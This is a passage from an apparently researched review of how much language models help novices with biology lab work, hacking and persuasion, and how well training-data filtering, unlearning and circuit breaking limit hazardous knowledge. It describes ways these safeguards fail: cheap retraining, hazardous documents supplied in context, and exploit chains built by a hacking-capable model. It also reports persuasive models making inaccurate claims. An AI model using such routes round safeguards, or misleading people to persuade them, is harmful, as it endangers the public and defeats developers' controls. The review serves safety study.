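Brent and McKelvey cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who, without formal expertise, carried out complex chemical syntheses to make explosives for an attack in 2011. They also cite past efforts to document how scientists produce viruses, which they take to show that text can convey such work. In addition, they held long conversations with three models from 2024 (Llama 3.1 405B, ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) about recovering a live virus from synthetic DNA, and judged the guidance accurate. From these examples they drew up a list of "elements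 of success", such as acquiring materials and performing technical procedures, that a model can describe in words.

The Norwegian case shows that a complex technical project does not always require a teacher. But the man worked with chemicals, not living material, and one success is weak evidence of how often people fail, since those who give up rarely leave a record. He also had to do the work to succeed, so the case is better evidence that a determined person can learn practical skills alone than that the project required none.

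The conversations with models test only the instructions the models give. An expert can recognise a correct answer, but a beginner may not be able to follow it, or may not ask the question that would produce it. Similarly, Ryle's pupil accepts every premise but still can't draw the conclusion.

Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, written with four colleagues at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, make a more careful version of the argument. They point out that people use "tacit knowledge" for anything from handling a pipette to diagnosing a failure that nobody has seen before, and that these take very different amounts of time to learn:

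| Laboratory skill | Time to learn, as Jia and colleagues estimate it |
|---|---|
| Basic manual techniques | Days with supervision, weeks without |
| Carrying out a procedure in order and on time | Weeks to months |
| Recognising common failures | Weeks to months |
| Adjusting a procedure to local conditions | Months to years |
| Diagnosing failures that no document covers | Years |

The estimates are based on the team's combined experience of about 60 years of laboratory work, not on measurements. To support them, Jia and colleagues cite the 131,500 biology and biomedical science degrees that American universities awarded in 2022 and the 7,500 students who enter an international engineering biology competition each year. But those students have teachers and teammates, which a person working in secret may not have.

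They accept that the need for expert judgement is a barrier to novices, but argue that the simplest route to harm doesn't require it. Both sides think that some laboratory knowledge takes years to acquire, but they disagree about whether an attacker would need it. Public evidence can't settle that, but it can show how far novices get with a model's help.

### Written tests of unwritten knowledge

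SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test is the most widely used test of practical laboratory knowledge in language models. It has 322 questions about what has gone wrong in an experiment and what to do next. Each question comes with a list of statements, and the model or person must select all the true statements and no others. Random guessing would succeed one time in 16 with four statements and one time in 1,024 with ten.

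According to the Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, SecureBio gave portions of the test to three dozen leading virologists, who averaged 22%. The latest models scored 55–61%, about as well as teams of top virologists. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 had already outperformed 94% of the experts on questions in their own specialisms.

OpenAI tests its models on its own multiple-choice questions about tacit knowledge and troubleshooting. Some of the answers are obscure to anyone outside the field, and others are familiar mainly to people who have tried the procedure. OpenAI compares the models' scores with two expert baselines. The first is 63%, the score of a PhD-level expert who did better than about 80% of the others, and the second is 80%, the score for the experts' consensus.

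The 17-point gap between those baselines may help explain why models do so well. Practical knowledge is spread across many people, each of whom has seen only some of the failures. A model trained on the writing of thousands of specialists can combine what they have reported, as a team does. It could then outscore nearly every individual specialist without having any ability the group lacks.

Both tests use answer keys, so they can only cover knowledge that someone can write down. High scores are good evidence that models know many things manuals leave out, but they don't show what happens when an untrained person tries to use that knowledge.

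### Novices at a desk

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested this with people working at computers. ("In silico" means on a computer.) The 57 participants had little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Ten had backgrounds in subjects such as English and philosophy, and answered written questions over two months, alternating between using models and using only the internet. The other 47 could program, and most did a single long task, either with models or with only the internet. The work came from eight sets of biology questions and tasks, including the Virology Capabilities Test, and participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

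Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Experts with the internet but no models had also answered four of the question sets, and the novices with models did better than the experts on three of them.

The multiplier makes the change in what people could do sound larger than it was. A blog post, *Novice Uplift?* (2026), puts average accuracy at 5% without models and 17% with them, so novices with models still got about five answers in six wrong. The comparison with experts also favoured the novices, since experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question. Just ten people answered most of the written questions, so one or two unusually able or careless participants could noticeably change the result.

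Even so, the effect is large, and older studies found much smaller ones. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes an OpenAI experiment with 100 participants in which GPT-4 gave at most a mild uplift over internet access, too small to distinguish from chance. It also describes a RAND exercise that found no significant difference between attack plans made with and without a model. The tasks varied between studies, but better models are the most obvious reason for the larger effect.

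Zhang and colleagues also found that models working alone often scored higher than novices using them, who reached 28% on the Virology Capabilities Test. So the novices must often have failed to ask for the right answer, or to recognise it when they got it. They had a lot of time and the tests required no manual work, so a lack of manual skill can't explain their lower scores.

### Novices in a laboratory

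Until 2026, the published studies of novices doing hands-on laboratory work with a model's help were short or had ten or fewer participants. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a far larger study, which the research organisation Active Site ran in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. One of the study's designers explains in a post for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, that models had begun to beat experts on written tests, but nobody knew whether the models would help a novice do laboratory work.

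The team recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Everyone received safety training and a four-hour course in using language models. The team then randomly assigned 77 people to use models and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. The models came from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the filters that block hazardous biology questions switched off.

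Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They worked on five tasks that together imitate the laboratory work of making a virus from a known genetic sequence, using a harmless virus as a stand-in. The team told them what to achieve but not how. They chose their own materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and they could try each task as often as they liked. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group had produced them.

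The main measure, fixed in advance, was completion of the three core tasks. Four people with models (5.2%) completed them, as did five people without models (6.6%). If models made no difference, a result at least this favourable to them would occur about three-quarters of the time.

The group with models did have a higher success rate on four of the five individual tasks. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without. That difference was just short of statistical significance. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, a statistically significant difference. People with models also finished this task about six days sooner.

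### What the low completion rates mean

Nine completions among 153 people are too few to show much about the effect of models. If two more people with models had finished, that group would have been ahead. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the completion rate with models to the rate without them runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so models could have cut completion by about three-quarters or more than doubled it.

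The team had expected many more successes, as had the biologists and experienced forecasters who made predictions in a companion study:

| Completion of the core tasks | Internet only (%) | With models (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The team's planning assumption | 18.8 | 40.4 |
| Average forecast | 12.0 | 27.0 |
| Actual result | 6.6 | 5.2 |

Because so few people finished, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. It is good evidence against the large effect the team planned for, but it can't rule out a moderate one.

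Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in a statistical model that allowed for differences between tasks and between people. They estimated that access to language models multiplied the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.4, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62, and that the probability of at least some benefit was about 86%. This analysis is less reliable than the measure they fixed in advance, because they designed it after seeing how few people had finished.

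They also divided the four later tasks into 22 steps. At 21 of those steps, a larger share of the group with models succeeded. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a person can reach a late step only by completing the earlier ones, so a single early advantage is counted repeatedly. A separate analysis of how far each person got estimated an 81% to 96% probability that the models helped, depending on the task. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* describes the results as a positive trend that falls short of statistical significance, which seems fair.

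A modest effect on each task could still have a large effect on a whole project. Suppose a person has a 40% chance of completing each of three tasks. The chance of completing all three is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 6.4%. If the chance for each task rises to 50%, the chance of completing all three rises to 12.5%, almost double. The trial was too small to show whether this happens in practice.

### Bad hands or bad advice?

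The trial's results for individual tasks don't fit well with the idea that tacit knowledge is the barrier, though many commentators took the trial as confirming it. Growing cells requires sterile technique and judging whether cells look healthy, which people traditionally learn from a mentor. The team therefore expected it to be hard, but more than half of the people with only the internet succeeded. Participants did much worse at assembling DNA, which begins with a computer exercise in analysing sequences.

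In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) examined that task with colleagues at SecureBio and RAND. Before starting lab work, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a collection and a suitable way to join them. Of the 60 people who had access to models and requested materials, the original analysis counted 56 as having chosen correctly. Only 12 of the 60 finished, so most people seemed to have a good plan but fail to carry it out.

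But many of the 56 had requested several pieces, some right and some wrong. Rodriguez and colleagues read the participants' notebooks to see what they had used in their last attempt. Of the 60 people, 27 had used the wrong pieces, and four more had used the right pieces but the wrong method. The other 29 had a plan that could have worked. The 12 who succeeded are 41% of those 29, compared with 21% of the 56.

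Models had given much of the wrong advice. Joe Torres, one of the senior researchers on the trial, told a reporter that they would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". A mistake like this has nothing to do with dexterity, because the right choice can be stated in a sentence, like the name of the statistical distribution that agents needed for the flood task in SkillsBench.

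The reanalysis still shows a practical barrier. Seventeen of the 29 people with a workable plan failed, even with up to eight weeks and as many attempts as they wanted. Those 29 may also have been more capable than the rest, in which case their 41% success rate overstates how well the others would have done with better advice. If all 60 had started with a workable plan and succeeded at the same rate, about 25 would have finished the task instead of 12, but more than half would still have failed.

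### Why the desk and the bench give different answers

The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that models may provide much more uplift for digital analysis than for physical laboratory work. Hands-on skill must account for some of the difference. In the trial, both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. A video can show things that are difficult to convey in writing, such as how to hold a tool or what a healthy culture looks like, though a viewer still has to practise. An external store can hold videos as well as documents, so it isn't limited to what people can put into words.

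How much a model helps also depends on who is asking. Experts write the questions in the Virology Capabilities Test, so each question already contains the relevant observations in the right technical terms. In the laboratory, a novice has to notice that something is wrong, decide which details matter and describe them. In the retrieval experiments, noticing a gap and framing a query were also the steps that depended most on background knowledge. Uploading images might have avoided some of this difficulty, but 40% of the participants with access to models never uploaded any.

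Hong and colleagues found that people who used the models heavily were not significantly more successful at growing cells than people who used them lightly. Over the eight weeks, participants with models came to think that the models had helped them less, while those without models became more convinced that models would have helped. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* proposes that people with basic university training in biology may gain more from models than complete novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. The trial found no sign of this in the cell-growing task, but none of its participants had much laboratory experience.

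Mistakes also have worse consequences in the lab than on a written test, where a wrong answer loses one mark. A wrong choice of materials can waste days of work and leave the novice unsure which step failed. The novice then needs the kind of diagnostic skill that Jia and colleagues say takes years to learn, unless the model can find the fault from a beginner's description.

So the available evidence supports neither side completely. Facts and advice that can be put into words account for more of the difficulty than the older position implied, since 31 of the 60 people with models who requested materials for the DNA task used the wrong pieces or the wrong method. But there is a large gap between having accurate instructions and producing a finished result, and Brent and McKelvey's conversations with models could not have shown it. The trial also left out much of a real project. The team supplied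 the laboratory and the materials, simplified some tasks, and never asked anyone to combine the tasks into one continuous project.

### Newer models and automated laboratories

The models in the trial date from mid-2025 and are now well behind the best ones. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, and that they handle badly written questions better. The researchers expect a repeat of the trial could find more uplift. This is plausible for the planning stage, but it is a prediction about people based on tests of models.

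Nobody appears to have published a completed laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models. Such a trial could considerably change experts' estimates of danger. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters thought a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a future trial found a fivefold uplift. The upper end of the 2025 trial's range was a 2.6-fold uplift.

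Machines may also take over some of the handwork. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) describes AutoDNA, a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University where AI agents turn a plain-language request into a molecular biology experiment and operate the instruments. The person making the request needs less skill because engineers have built some of it into the equipment, as with Collins's bicycle-balancing machine.

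AutoDNA still relied on people to prepare its materials, deal with some equipment failures and interpret some results. Its demonstrations involved only DNA and related molecules, not living cells or animals. Turner notes that they don't show that a novice could use such a laboratory for dangerous work. But if laboratories like this become common, a user's lack of manual skill will be less of a barrier, and the agents' knowledge and the requests that the laboratory's owners allow will matter more.

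## Are hacking and persuasion facts or skills?

A language model can hack and persuade using only text and computer commands. Neither requires a laboratory, so a user's lack of manual skill is no protection. Whether an external store could control these abilities depends on which facts and skills the model itself needs.

### Known flaws and new ones

Attackers break into computers by exploiting software flaws, and public databases list many thousands of them, usually with the affected versions and the fix. Each entry is a specific fact of the kind that Co-LMLM's annotators moved into a store. Entries also go out of date, because a flaw is much less useful to an attacker once most owners have installed the fix. Even an ordinary model has to look up flaws reported after its training.

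But an attacker who knows about a flaw still needs an exploit, which is a program that takes advantage of it, and often has to combine several exploits. Unreported flaws aren't on any list, so someone has to find them by studying the software. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) write that the company's model Claude Mythos Preview could find complex flaws, but that its ability to turn them into exploits and combine those into complete attacks worried them most.

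### Where Claude Mythos Preview's ability came from

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 and at first released it only to selected companies and open-source developers, because it was so good at hacking. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) write in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* that Anthropic "did not explicitly train" the model to hack. They say the ability came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and working without supervision, which also made the model better at fixing flaws.

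Their tests show that the model wasn't just remembering known flaws. They gave it a program's source code in an environment with no internet access and asked it to find a flaw. It found many that nobody had reported, so no database could have supplied them. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

In another test, the models tried to exploit known flaws in the Firefox browser. Anthropic's previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, produced a working exploit only twice in several hundred attempts. When the researchers repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it produced 181 working exploits. The flaws were the same, so a longer list of flaws can't explain the improvement.

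Users need little skill of their own. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model to find a serious flaw overnight and had a working exploit the next morning. They were software engineers, but unlike the novices in the biology trial, they didn't have to carry out the model's advice themselves.

However, a model that finds a new software flaw may still be drawing on security texts. Many new flaws are of familiar kinds, which the model could have learned from published reports, much as a chess master recognises familiar patterns in a new position. Even if Anthropic didn't set out to teach hacking, ordinary web text contains a lot about security. *RedSage* (2026) describes a security model whose developers selected about 11.7 billion tokens of such text from a web collection of about 15 trillion. Specialist advice also helps agents that can already program. Skill files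 raised their pass rate on SkillsBench's cybersecurity tasks by about 19 points.

Some indirect evidence supports Carlini and colleagues' explanation. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview made large gains over Opus 4.6 on many benchmarks, as one would expect if its hacking ability came from a general improvement. The research organisation Epoch AI notes that sceptics of the fuss over Mythos Preview point to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which does about as well on a range of security benchmarks. If the sceptics are right, the ability doesn't depend on anything unique to Anthropic's training.

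### A simulated company network

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Mythos Preview on a simulated 32-step attack that runs from exploring a company's network to taking it over. AISI estimates that the attack would take a person 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model was the first to complete all 32 steps, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model.

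A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The newer Mythos Preview also succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts at a second simulated attack, which no model had completed before.

These networks were easier targets than many real ones because nobody was defending them and the models weren't penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, poorly defended networks once it has access, but can't say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

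The simulation shows that the model can put many steps together, which takes more than looking up a flaw. It doesn't show where that ability came from, because AISI compared finished models and did not vary their training data. A model might complete more steps because it has learned more about how companies set up their networks, because it plans better, or because it can work for longer without losing track.

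AISI's measurements of progress are slightly more informative. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of security task that leading models could complete with 80% reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. METR's results for general software tasks imply a doubling time of 4.2 months. We would expect similar rates if hacking ability depends on programming ability, but they could also arise if developers were improving both separately. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than the security trend implied, and AISI doesn't yet know whether progress has sped up permanently.

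### Would removing security texts work?

If hacking ability comes mostly from general coding skill, removing security texts from training should do less to prevent hacking than removing biology texts does to prevent biological work. A model that has read no virology has few other ways to learn it, but a model trained without security texts can still learn to program, and software flaws are programming mistakes. It would probably lack knowledge of known flaws and specialist tools but keep much of its ability to find new flaws. Removing programming texts as well would be more effective, but few developers would want to sell a model that can't write software.

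Filtering works well in the fields closest to biological weapons. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) found that it reduced a model's score to chance level on one kind of test of knowledge related to biological threats. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical text one token at a time. They report that, for their largest models, this reduced performance on medicine as much as a 7,000-fold cut in training computation would. Those models had up to 1.8 billion parameters, according to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026).

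*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) comes closest to testing filtering in cybersecurity. The researchers trained models with 800 million parameters on 16 billion tokens of web pages, code and scientific papers, plus about 40 million tokens on each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. They compared models trained without some of these subjects to a model with a removable part for each subject, much like the reserved weights in Selective Gradient Masking.

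Both methods made the models worse at predicting text on the removed subjects but mostly preserved their performance on other subjects. Across models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, larger models lost more performance on the removed subjects, compared with ordinary models of the same size.

But Roland and colleagues measured how well the models predicted text, and their cybersecurity text consisted of academic papers. A model could be poor at predicting the wording of a security paper and still be good at spotting a mistake in a program. The filtered models had also read plenty of code, which Carlini and colleagues think hacking ability develops from.

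A direct test would be to train two large models that differ only in whether their training data includes security texts, then compare them on hacking tasks. A second pair, trained with and without biology texts, would show whether filtering works better in biology. No published test of this kind seems to exist, so the idea that filtering works less well for hacking is still a prediction, though a reasonable one. The test would be expensive, because a model small enough to train cheaply would probably be too poor at hacking for filtering to make a measurable difference.

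When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, it said that it had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the model's hacking abilities during training. Opus 4.7 was still better at programming than Opus 4.6, so if the efforts worked, hacking may be easier to separate from programming than Carlini and colleagues' explanation suggests. But the announcement didn't describe the method or report how much ability it removed. Opus 4.7 is also less capable than Mythos Preview in general, which could by itself explain why it is worse at hacking.

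### What makes a model persuasive

With persuasion, researchers have varied the possible causes one at a time. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 people in the UK each talked with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. They rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with a position before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers compared the participants' final ratings with those of people who had no persuasive conversation.

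| What changed | Gain in persuasion (points) |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much training computation, mostly from larger models and more text | 1.59 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size as the older one | 3.50 |
| A second model choosing the most persuasive reply, with open models | 2.32 |
| The same method with leading commercial models | 0.63 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence, compared with a plain instruction to persuade | 2.29 |
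| Information about the person | 0.43 |

Size mattered less than how developers trained the model after its original training and what they told it to do. When a second model chose its replies, a Llama model with only 8 billion parameters went from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with the older GPT-4o. Training the open models to imitate successful conversations had no clear effect.

Models that made more checkable claims were generally more persuasive. Across the different instructions, each extra claim went with a gain of about 0.3 points. The number of claims explained an estimated 44% of the differences between all versions tested, and 75% among the commercial models.

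When models made more claims, those claims were often less accurate. When told to use facts and evidence, the newer GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, and 62% of them were accurate. When given other instructions, it made fewer than 10, and 78% were accurate.

### Models against expert persuaders

In June 2026 a team with several of the same members published *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), and in September it surveyed the participants again. The paper compared models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 with several groups of people, including debaters who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid research time, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

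| Human persuaders | Effect of the humans (points) | Lead of the AI models (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| The best tenth of entrants to a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

For the coaching, 43 of the debaters returned and spent about eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place. They then made about 54% more claims per conversation, but the improvement in their persuasiveness was too small to distinguish from chance.

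In a separate experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 and professional fundraisers asked people to donate part of a £1 bonus to charity. The model raised donations by 21 pence per person and the fundraisers by 7 pence.

Most of the effect on opinions had faded when the team surveyed people five to ten months later. Among those who replied, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to detect. The team also detected no lasting effect on donations. All the conversations were in writing between strangers, so the results may not apply to a face-to-face talk with someone the listener trusts.

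### Having facts or using them

The debaters had researched their issues and still lost, so a lack of facts is unlikely to be the main reason. Speed seems to matter more. The models wrote about 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote about 54 words in a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and its estimated lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6).

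That experiment changed length, delay and the number of claims together, so we can't tell whether the claims alone made the difference. People also felt less well understood by the slower AI. The coached debaters' 54% increase was only about 1.6 claims, bringing them to four or five per conversation. They were as persuasive as an AI that made 12, so they must have made more persuasive claims or persuaded people in some other way.

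The 2025 experiments also suggest that choosing among a model's replies can make it more persuasive. The second model only picked from replies that the first had written, so it couldn't give the first model any new facts. With this selection, open models became 2.32 points more persuasive but made only about 1.15 more claims per conversation. At 0.3 points per claim, the extra claims would account for about 0.35 points, or 15% of the gain. This estimate is rough, because the value per claim comes from comparing different instructions, but it suggests that much of the gain came from which claims the model made and how it put them.

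Likewise, telling models to use facts and evidence only made them use more of what they could already say. Larger models store more facts, yet GPT-4.5 was less persuasive than the newer version of GPT-4o, which is probably much smaller.

Claims don't have to be true to persuade. In the 2026 experiments, accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same association with persuasion, and people mostly couldn't tell them apart. In 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make information up, which had no clear effect on its persuasiveness. But the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, so this was a weak test of whether making things up affects persuasion.

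Persuasion therefore seems to depend mainly on producing relevant, plausible claims quickly and fitting them to the conversation. A store could supply better evidence, and its owner could withhold particular figures. But a fluent model without the store could still argue from general knowledge or invent figures. None of these experiments compared the same model with and without access to facts, so they can't show how much less persuasive a model would be without them.

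## What protection does keeping hazardous knowledge outside the weights give?

Biology is a better candidate for an external store than persuasion, because people can write down much of what a would-be attacker lacks. But a store can control access to those facts only if they are missing from the model's weights. The LMLMs built so far are too small to test this with hazardous knowledge. The best evidence comes from data filtering, which shows what a model can do when hazardous documents were never in its training text, whether the developer deleted them or moved them to a restricted database.

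### Filtering hazardous biology from training

For *Deep Ignorance*, Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters. They trained each model on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens that included more science and practice questions.

To build the filter, the team used a language model to list technical terms from about 15,000 papers on subjects related to biological weapons. The final list had 6,178 terms. The strong filter removed every document that contained at least two of them, which was 8.42% of documents in the main stage of training and 9.36% in the final stage. A weaker filter passed the flagged documents to a small classifier and kept those classified as harmless. Even when the team used the classifier throughout, filtering added less than 1% to the computation.

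The team tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. Many of the questions are easy to guess. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, and three other models all got about a third of the questions right from the options alone. The researchers dropped those questions from the multiple-choice test. They also made a version in which the model never saw the options together, and measured the probability it assigned to each answer separately.

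| Test | No filter (%) | Strong filter (%) | Strong filter, then weak for the final stage (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard-related biology, multiple choice | 43.0 | 35.4 | 34.0 |
| Hazard-related biology, answers scored separately | 36.3 | 24.4 | 26.8 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 44.9 | 43.2 | 44.8 |
| PIQA (everyday physical sense) | 76.4 | 75.7 | 76.9 |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 47.1 | 47.3 | 54.1 |
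| HellaSwag (likely continuations) | 55.8 | 55.9 | 55.8 |

Random guessing would score 25% on both biology tests. The strongly filtered model scored at that level when it couldn't compare the options, but about 10 points higher when it could. Some of those 10 points may come from better guessing rather than knowledge. The general scores hardly fell. The seven-point rise on LAMBADA has no obvious connection with biology, so scores probably vary by a few points between training runs for other reasons.

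The filters also removed a lot of harmless text. A random sample included a paper on hepatitis B, a news report on oil prices during the Covid pandemic and an encyclopedia article about a basketball tournament that the pandemic cut short. The general tests would not show whether the model had become less useful to a doctor or a vaccine researcher. The team left virology out of its test of harmless biology because it overlapped too much with what they were trying to remove.

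### Resistance to retraining

Anyone who downloads a model's weights can train it further. To test how quickly this could restore the missing knowledge, the team trained the filtered models on 305 million tokens of hazard-related papers over 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted this training more than ten times as long as models with the best safeguards added after training.

One of those safeguards was circuit breaking, which scrambles a finished model's internal activity when the model processes hazardous text. Further training soon undid it, even when the training text was ordinary Wikipedia articles. The filtered models learned no hazardous biology from the same articles.

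However, *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* puts the computing cost of undoing the filter in *Deep Ignorance* at less than $100 for someone who already has suitable text. The text may cost much more. The WMDP questions and documents cost over $200,000 to produce, and they are only a harmless stand-in for hazardous material. O'Brien and colleagues therefore expect good training data to be a bigger obstacle than computing power.

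That obstacle disappears when the data are public. The protein study covered models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. Leaving all viral proteins out of training made the models worse at predicting viral proteins and hardly affected their predictions for other proteins. The missing sequences are mostly in public databases, and training on them restored the lost performance. This took less than $80 of computing even for the largest model, which has 3 billion parameters.

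A developer can also train a model to be worse at a subject. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, filtered medical documents out of the training text. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they used some of those documents for one step that made the model worse at predicting medical text. At 1 billion parameters, the model needed 2.09 million tokens of medical papers to catch up with one trained on unfiltered text, about 20 times as many as after filtering alone. At 113 million parameters, it needed only 3 times as many as after filtering alone.

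But 2 million tokens is only about 0.01% of that model's training data. It is also far less than the 305 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, probably in large part because the two studies measured different things. A model can get better at predicting medical prose by learning its vocabulary and style, but it has to learn obscure facts one at a time.

### When the missing facts are in the context

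Retraining a model takes some expertise, but giving it a document takes none. *Deep Ignorance* used 1,000 multiple-choice questions that Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote from the abstracts of hazard-related papers. An expert would already know the answers, while anyone else would find the questions hard without the abstract and trivial with it. With the abstract in context, the filtered models did well, as did the unfiltered model.

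Ilia Shumailov and colleagues had predicted this in *UnUnlearning* (2024). They argued that even a perfect method of removing knowledge can't stop a model from acting on that knowledge once someone supplies it, so providers still have to check the model's inputs and outputs. Shilov and colleagues expect models with deleted parts to have the same weakness.

A model's ability to use facts supplied in its context weakens this protection, but a store is useful only because of that ability. *Forget to Know, Remember to Use* (2025) treats losing it as a fault. In one example, a model had unlearned the facts about a geology writer from Karachi and was then given the relevant fact in context. With one standard unlearning method, the model placed her in Tokyo, and with another it produced gibberish. With the paper's own method, the model could use the fact.

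Circuit breaking stopped filtered models from using the hazardous abstracts, so the two safeguards protect against different attacks. But no combination of safeguards worked when a model was retrained and then asked a question with the abstract attached. Circuit breaking would also prevent a trusted biologist's model from using what it read from a restricted store.

*Deep Ignorance* made its test with abstracts easier by supplying exactly the right document. It didn't test whether its models could find the right paper themselves, and a filtered model may be bad at noticing that it needs a document and at writing a search query.

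O'Brien and colleagues also suggest that a model with a search tool adds little danger, since a person could use the same tool. The study of novices at computers gives some reason to doubt this, because people did much better with models than with the internet alone. But those models also had their own knowledge, so the result doesn't show how much a filtered model with a search tool would help.

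### Finer filters and larger models

Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, describe a similar experiment at Anthropic. They filtered text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and trained a model of "medium" size from scratch. Its accuracy on WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, where guessing scores 25%. They express this as a share of the margin over guessing:

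(33.7 − 30.8) ÷ (33.7 − 25) = 2.9 ÷ 8.7, or about 33%

By the same calculation, the strong filter in *Deep Ignorance* removed 42% of the margin on multiple-choice questions, and all of it when the model couldn't compare the options. This is only a rough comparison, because the two studies used different models and questions, and Anthropic's unfiltered model had little hazardous knowledge for filtering to remove.

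Anthropic's filtered model did not get significantly worse at prose, code, mathematics or general exam questions. Stricter filtering mainly harmed performance in chemistry and biology. The researchers also found it hard to choose a good filter. A large model was the best of six methods at sorting made-up examples into harmful and harmless. But when they added it as a second check on real training text, filtering stopped working, and the trained model's score on the weapons questions rose slightly. They suspect that the real documents differed too much from the made-up ones.

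Rathi and Radford used medicine as a harmless stand-in for hazardous knowledge when they filtered single tokens. If a history of a city contains two sentences about a cholera outbreak, a token filter can remove only the medical phrases, while a document filter must keep or drop the whole text. In one version, the researchers masked the medical phrases, as LMLM training does with names and dates. In the other, they replaced the phrases with a blank marker.

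The version with blank markers worked better. It was equivalent to a 7,000-fold cut in training computation, compared with about 30-fold for document filtering. The largest model trained this way scored near chance on two medical exams and gave answers such as "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria". It was also slightly worse at biology, but not at other subjects. Retraining it to match an unfiltered model took 13 times as much medical text as undoing a standard unlearning method.

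In both Rathi and Radford's models and the protein models, the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened as model size increased. This does not mean that larger filtered models knew less than smaller ones. In the protein study, increasing the size from 8 million to 3 billion parameters improved an unfiltered model's predictions about viral mutations by 0.196, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with laboratory results. A filtered model improved by 0.071, about a third as much. Anthropic reported results for only one size, and the *Deep Ignorance* models were all the same size.

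The trend might not continue. Rathi and Radford warn that a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous subject from the few passages a filter misses, or from a few examples in its context. The studies that report model sizes used models far smaller than today's leading ones.

### Behaviour that needs no special knowledge

Filtering seems to work poorly against some other kinds of harm. Teams led by Pratyush Maini and Kenneth Li filtered toxic and other harmful text out of training data. After safety training, models trained on the filtered data were sometimes easier to trick than models trained on unfiltered data. Both teams suggested that a model may need to know what bad behaviour looks like to avoid it.

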